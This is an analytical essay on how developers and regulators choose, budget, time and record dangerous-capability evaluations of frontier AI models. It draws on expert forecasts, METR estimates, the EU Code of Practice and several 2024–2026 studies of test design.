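Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". To judge the model's research ability, the company also surveyed 18 staff. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold that discussion this time.

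Checking that people have understood a question is reasonable. But if a company follows up only the worrying answers, the number of worrying answers can fall but not rise, because nobody finds out whether some of the reassuring answers were also mistakes. It would be fairer to have an outsider ask everyone the same follow-up questions, and to publish the answers from before and after.

Staff also estimated that the model made them, on average, roughly four times as productive as they would be without AI. The developers METR studied show how wrong such estimates can be. Even an accurate estimate for individuals wouldn't show how much faster the company's research is moving overall. If AI speeds up two-thirds of the work fourfold and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes only twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI progress in general could be limited in the same way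 if many bottlenecks prove hard to overcome, but they leave open whether that will happen.

The dispute continued with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for accelerating AI research. Zvi objects that, only days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. This outside estimate came in time for the decision, but it was for a different internal model, so people could still disagree about whether it applied to Mythos 5.2. Zvi considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

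### Did the losing side change its mind?

The developers in METR's first trial expected a time saving of 24%, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. Their own experience hadn't led them to correct their estimate, but they weren't rejecting the measured result, which they didn't know when they gave the second figure. CRUX's published survey contains only the forecasts made before the runs, so it doesn't show whether the coauthor who gave 95% has changed their mind.

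The test missed part of the central disagreement about self-improvement. People who expect rapid progress may think that agents can achieve it by improving measurable scores, without ever writing a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential. Narayanan, who helped to lead the study, doubts that improving scores will be enough, but according to MINT he is "very open" to the possibility that agents' limits in judgement and creativity could shift quickly. Both sides could therefore have predicted two rejections and kept their views. A test that addressed this disagreement would measure how much faster a whole research programme goes when agents do all the measurable work.

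The CRUX survey suggests a useful question to ask before any expensive test: "If the result goes against you, what will you think was wrong with the test?" On question 1 of the running example, Ada might say the agent's tools could fail, and Ben might say the replica network could be too easy. The organiser can then pay for a second set of tools and have an independent specialist inspect the network.

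## Choosing the set of tests and deciding when to stop

A second set of tools to satisfy Ada and an inspection of the network to satisfy Ben would both take money and time that could go to other questions. Considered on its own, a test is worth running if its net value (its expected benefit to the decision minus its cost) is positive. When several tests need the same people, the organiser also has to find the best combination.

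### Ranking tests under a budget

The usual method is to identify the resource that will run out first, then divide each test's net value by the amount of that resource it needs. Suppose the developer in the running example has enough money but only 12 days of its specialists' time. Besides the three full tests, it could use the earlier easy question set (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.30) on question 1 and a stronger test (sensitivity 0.98) on question 3. The numbers of days and the costs of these two extra tests are made up.

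| Test | Value | Cost | Net value | Days | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, easy question set | 2.01 | 0.3 | 1.71 | 1 | 1.71 |
| Question 1, full test | 5.44 | 2 | 3.44 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Question 2, full test | 6.30 | 2 | 4.30 | 8 | 0.54 |
| Question 3, stronger test | 2.52 | 2 | 0.52 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Question 3, full test | 0 | 2 | −2.00 | 4 | Below zero |

If the developer worked down the last column, it would set aside five days for the two tests on question 1, have too little time left for question 2, and finish with the stronger test on question 3. These tests have a total net value of 3.98. The full tests on questions 1 and 2 also fit into 12 days and have a total net value of 7.74.

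The ranking fails here because each test must be run in full or not at all. With five tests there are only 32 possible sets, so the organiser can check them all. Ranking by net value per day works better when there are dozens of small tests to choose from.

### Overlap, screening and a reserve

The two tests on question 1 have net values of 1.71 and 3.44, but using both would be worth only 3.46, because they answer the same question. Similarly, a second run of the full test would add 1.12 to the value of the first, which is less than its cost of 2, even if the two runs' errors were unrelated. If both runs used the same faulty tools, the second would add nothing.

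A single test can also answer two questions. If one test could answer questions 1 and 2 with the usual accuracy for a total cost of 3, its net value would be 5.44 + 6.30 − 3 = 8.74, which is higher than the net value of two separate tests.

Screening means running the test that takes less specialist time first and continuing only if the model passes it. On question 1, there is a 27% chance that the model fails the easy question set and the developer can skip the full test. This saves about one specialist-day on average, which is as much as the screening takes. Either test can also miss a capable model, so screening raises the chance of missing one from 20% to 24% if the errors are independent. Screening is therefore barely worthwhile here. It would be more useful if the question set had a specificity of 0.50, since the chance of stopping early would rise to 44% and the net value to 3.98.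 On question 3, the same screening would be pointless, because a model that failed would still have a 0.20 probability of being capable.

The organiser should also keep some time for questions that nobody on the panel raised. For example, the developer could run the full test on question 2 and only the easy question set on question 1. This would take nine days and have a net value of 6.01. Reserving the remaining three days would therefore reduce the net value by 1.73. If specialists used those days to explore the model freely and found a dangerous capability that the developer would otherwise have released with ordinary safeguards, they would prevent a loss of 90. A 2% chance of such a discovery is enough to justify the reserve. The organiser can't tell from the panel's answers whether the chance is that high, and has to judge it from experience with earlier models.

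### Building tests for later models

Part of the budget goes on tests that the developer will need for future models. These could target the most severe capabilities or those just beyond what today's models can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this choice. It places all dangers on one scale of severity and assumes that tests never raise false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

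Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where the tests are better. When an AI system has crossed a threshold, the chance that the evaluators miss it is:

e^(−*A*), where *A* is the detection rate added up from the threshold to the system's true level

At a rate of 0.5 per unit, a system has a 61% chance of going undetected when it is one unit past the threshold and an 8% chance when it is five units past.

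Bova and colleagues simulate two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The scale of danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI becomes one unit more dangerous at each step. If the weaker programme tests the whole scale evenly, it misses the crossing just under 10% of the time and otherwise detects it after 1.5 steps on average. If its detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, it misses the crossing 40% of the time. With the same drop, the stronger programme misses it about 10% of the time. But if the threshold lies in the poorly tested part of the scale, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

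Evaluators who test only for the most severe capabilities see little sign of danger until AI has passed the threshold, so nobody has time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests of the most severe capabilities and tests close to the current frontier. Gekker and colleagues similarly advise testing both at the dangerous level and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can see progress.

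This early model doesn't show how to divide the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that they could not readily infer detection rates from published evaluations. The model also leaves out false alarms, which is a serious simplification because false alarms make a test less valuable.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) addresses a narrower version of the problem, how to divide a small number of trials among the scenarios in one test of an AI agent. Evaluators score in advance how serious a failure in each scenario would be, then update their estimate of how likely it is as results come in. They choose the next scenario partly at random, favouring those where failures look likely and serious. The method helped most when few trials were available. But if the seriousness scores are wrong, a dangerous scenario may get too few trials.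 According to the paper, a scenario with few trials should therefore be treated as unexamined rather than safe. An organiser should likewise describe untested capabilities as unexamined.

### Weighing information against burden

A regulator that wants to require a test has to justify the work it imposes on the developer. Under EU law, the requirement must be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how this might apply to AI. Several of them, including both lead authors, work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They describe three conditions:

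- Suitability: the test provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, scientifically rigorous and closely tied to the danger, and it should be able to detect meaningful changes in performance.
- Necessity: no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome.
- Balance: the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information.

The burden of a test includes computing, staff time, test development, and intrusion into the company's systems. The same test may burden a small company more than a large one.

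Mougan and colleagues apply the conditions to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the relevant code, so the test needs few resources, and failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to need the most resources. Each test provides something that the others can't provide with fewer resources, so all three can be necessary. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

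The comparison has no agreed unit. One test may be more informative about realism and another about small improvements, and Mougan and colleagues accept that someone has to make a value judgement about which matters more. A test can also meet their conditions by providing information about the risk without helping anyone make a decision. On question 3, the full test could move the probability from 0.60 to 0.25 or 0.92 without changing the choice of safeguards. Before requiring a test, a regulator should therefore also ask what the developer would do differently after each result.

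### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

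That chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), mentions expert interviews and panels only as examples of how a developer might gather information. It doesn't require a panel or set out a procedure for dealing with experts who disagree. Its commitments on testing are more detailed. Developers commit to running light tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a stage of training or an amount of computing, and to investigating further if the results call for it. They also commit to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which supports keeping a reserve.

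The appendices in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit developers to eliciting at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could, and to giving evaluators adequate time, staff and computing. The text gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 aren't directly comparable, because the 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, which evaluators can partly do before they get access. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

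A developer could meet all these commitments and still spend most of its effort on questions like question 3. The Code sets a standard for how well to test but largely leaves the developer to choose which tests to run.

### Acting on results in time

A test's value depends on someone changing the safeguards when the result calls for it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines a company where this was in doubt. The company's AI agent conducts live job interviews. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one every two weeks, but the company changed the agent's live version only three times.

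One of these changes came on 12 April. The estimated rate of critical failures, such as sound and video losing synchronisation, rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% around 9 May. It started falling before the next change to the live version on 16 July, and the records don't show why. Some of the failures may have been faults in the recordings.

Zhang and Esposito think the pattern suggests that repairs were scarcer than information. They note that a company that deliberately saved its changes for a few large releases would leave the same record. They also cannot show that the evaluations were useless. Reviewers also scored an unreleased version and saw it deteriorate sharply in May and June. That problem never reached live interviews, but nobody recorded whether the scores were the reason.

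In their theoretical model, if the company can't repair the agent or has already set its repair schedule, evaluation doesn't change how much it loses, so the programme's net value is minus its cost. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that releases a model before the results arrive. Suppose the losses on question 1 build up evenly over a year, and the developer starts with strict safeguards. If it can't change them until halfway through the year, the test is worth half as much, or 2.72. If it can't change them for eight months, the test is worth only 1.81, less than it costs. Before deciding which tests to run, the organiser should therefore ask how long it would take to change the safeguards. It may be better to spend the money on making them quicker to change.

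### The record to make before testing

Before the test begins, the organiser should write down the forecasts, the planned response and the point at which testing will stop. For the full test on question 1, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | Each expert's probability now and after each possible result; pooled figure 0.132 |
| Assumed error rates | Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9, with reasons |
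| Planned actions | Ordinary safeguards if the test finds nothing; strict ones if it finds the capability or the result is unclear |
| Responsibility | A named manager, who must act within a week |
| Stopping rule | One complete run; repeat only if the equipment fails |
| Reopening | A date, and a list of events that would bring it forward |

Bova and colleagues also suggest recording which results to expect if current estimates of danger are right and which if they are too low. A surprising result would then be evidence against the estimates.

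The stopping rule prevents a developer from repeating a test until it gives a convenient result. Each run has a 20% chance of missing a capable model. If the developer runs the test up to four times and reports only a reassuring result, the chance of missing the model rises to 59%, assuming the errors are independent. Any repeats should therefore be recorded, and the organiser should use every result to update the probability.

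### When to stop and when to reopen

The organiser can stop when no remaining test, or combination of tests, is worth more than it costs. One run is enough for question 1. If it finds nothing, a second run would be worth 1.39, less than its cost of 2. If it finds the capability, a second run would be worth nothing, because even a negative result would leave the probability at about 0.21.

Two tests can be useful together when neither is useful alone, as with the factors in a risk model. On question 3, two negative results from independent runs would lower the probability to 0.07 and justify ordinary safeguards. A single run is worth nothing, but the pair is worth 1.08. That is still less than the pair costs, so the developer should stop testing on question 3 too.

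Under the Code, developers must state the foreseeable conditions in which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs or something else seriously undermines the case. The examples that the European Commission gives are also good reasons to reopen a question:

- The model gains abilities through further training, new tools or more computing.
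- People start using it in a substantially different way.
- It, or a similar model, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Researchers find that a test was a poor guide to real use, or develop a much better one.

If the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions, for instance if their capabilities haven't changed. For question 1, six months would be soon enough if the chance of gaining the capability is 1% a month, but not if it is 3%.

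Developers can also leave a safety margin between tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set a margin in months or in growth in computing power. The tests must then show that the model is at least that far from the dangerous level. This works only if the developer keeps to its testing schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 24% for monitoring. The framework's developer said only that it "may" test more often if rapid progress makes the margin inadequate.

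When reopening a question, the organiser should first update the probabilities and repeat the calculation, because the new information may settle the choice of safeguards without another test.

### Signs that the process has gone wrong

Some problems are visible in the records of a few rounds of testing:

- Every possible result of a test leads to the same action.
- Results regularly arrive after the decision, or nobody has the authority to act on them.
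- The organiser repeats worrying tests but accepts reassuring ones the first time.
- Scores from different rounds come from different graders. In Zhang and Esposito's study, one reviewer was so much stricter than another that the raw scores hid the agent's improvement.
- The tests always go to the questions with the widest disagreement, or to those that are easiest to measure.
- Summaries describe untested capabilities as absent.

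The organiser can also compare how often tests changed decisions with how often they were expected to. Before the test on question 1, the developer has an 81% chance of ending up with different safeguards. If five independent tests each have an even chance of changing a decision, the probability that none does is about 3%. If none does, it is more likely that the forecasts were wrong or that the people in charge had already made up their minds.
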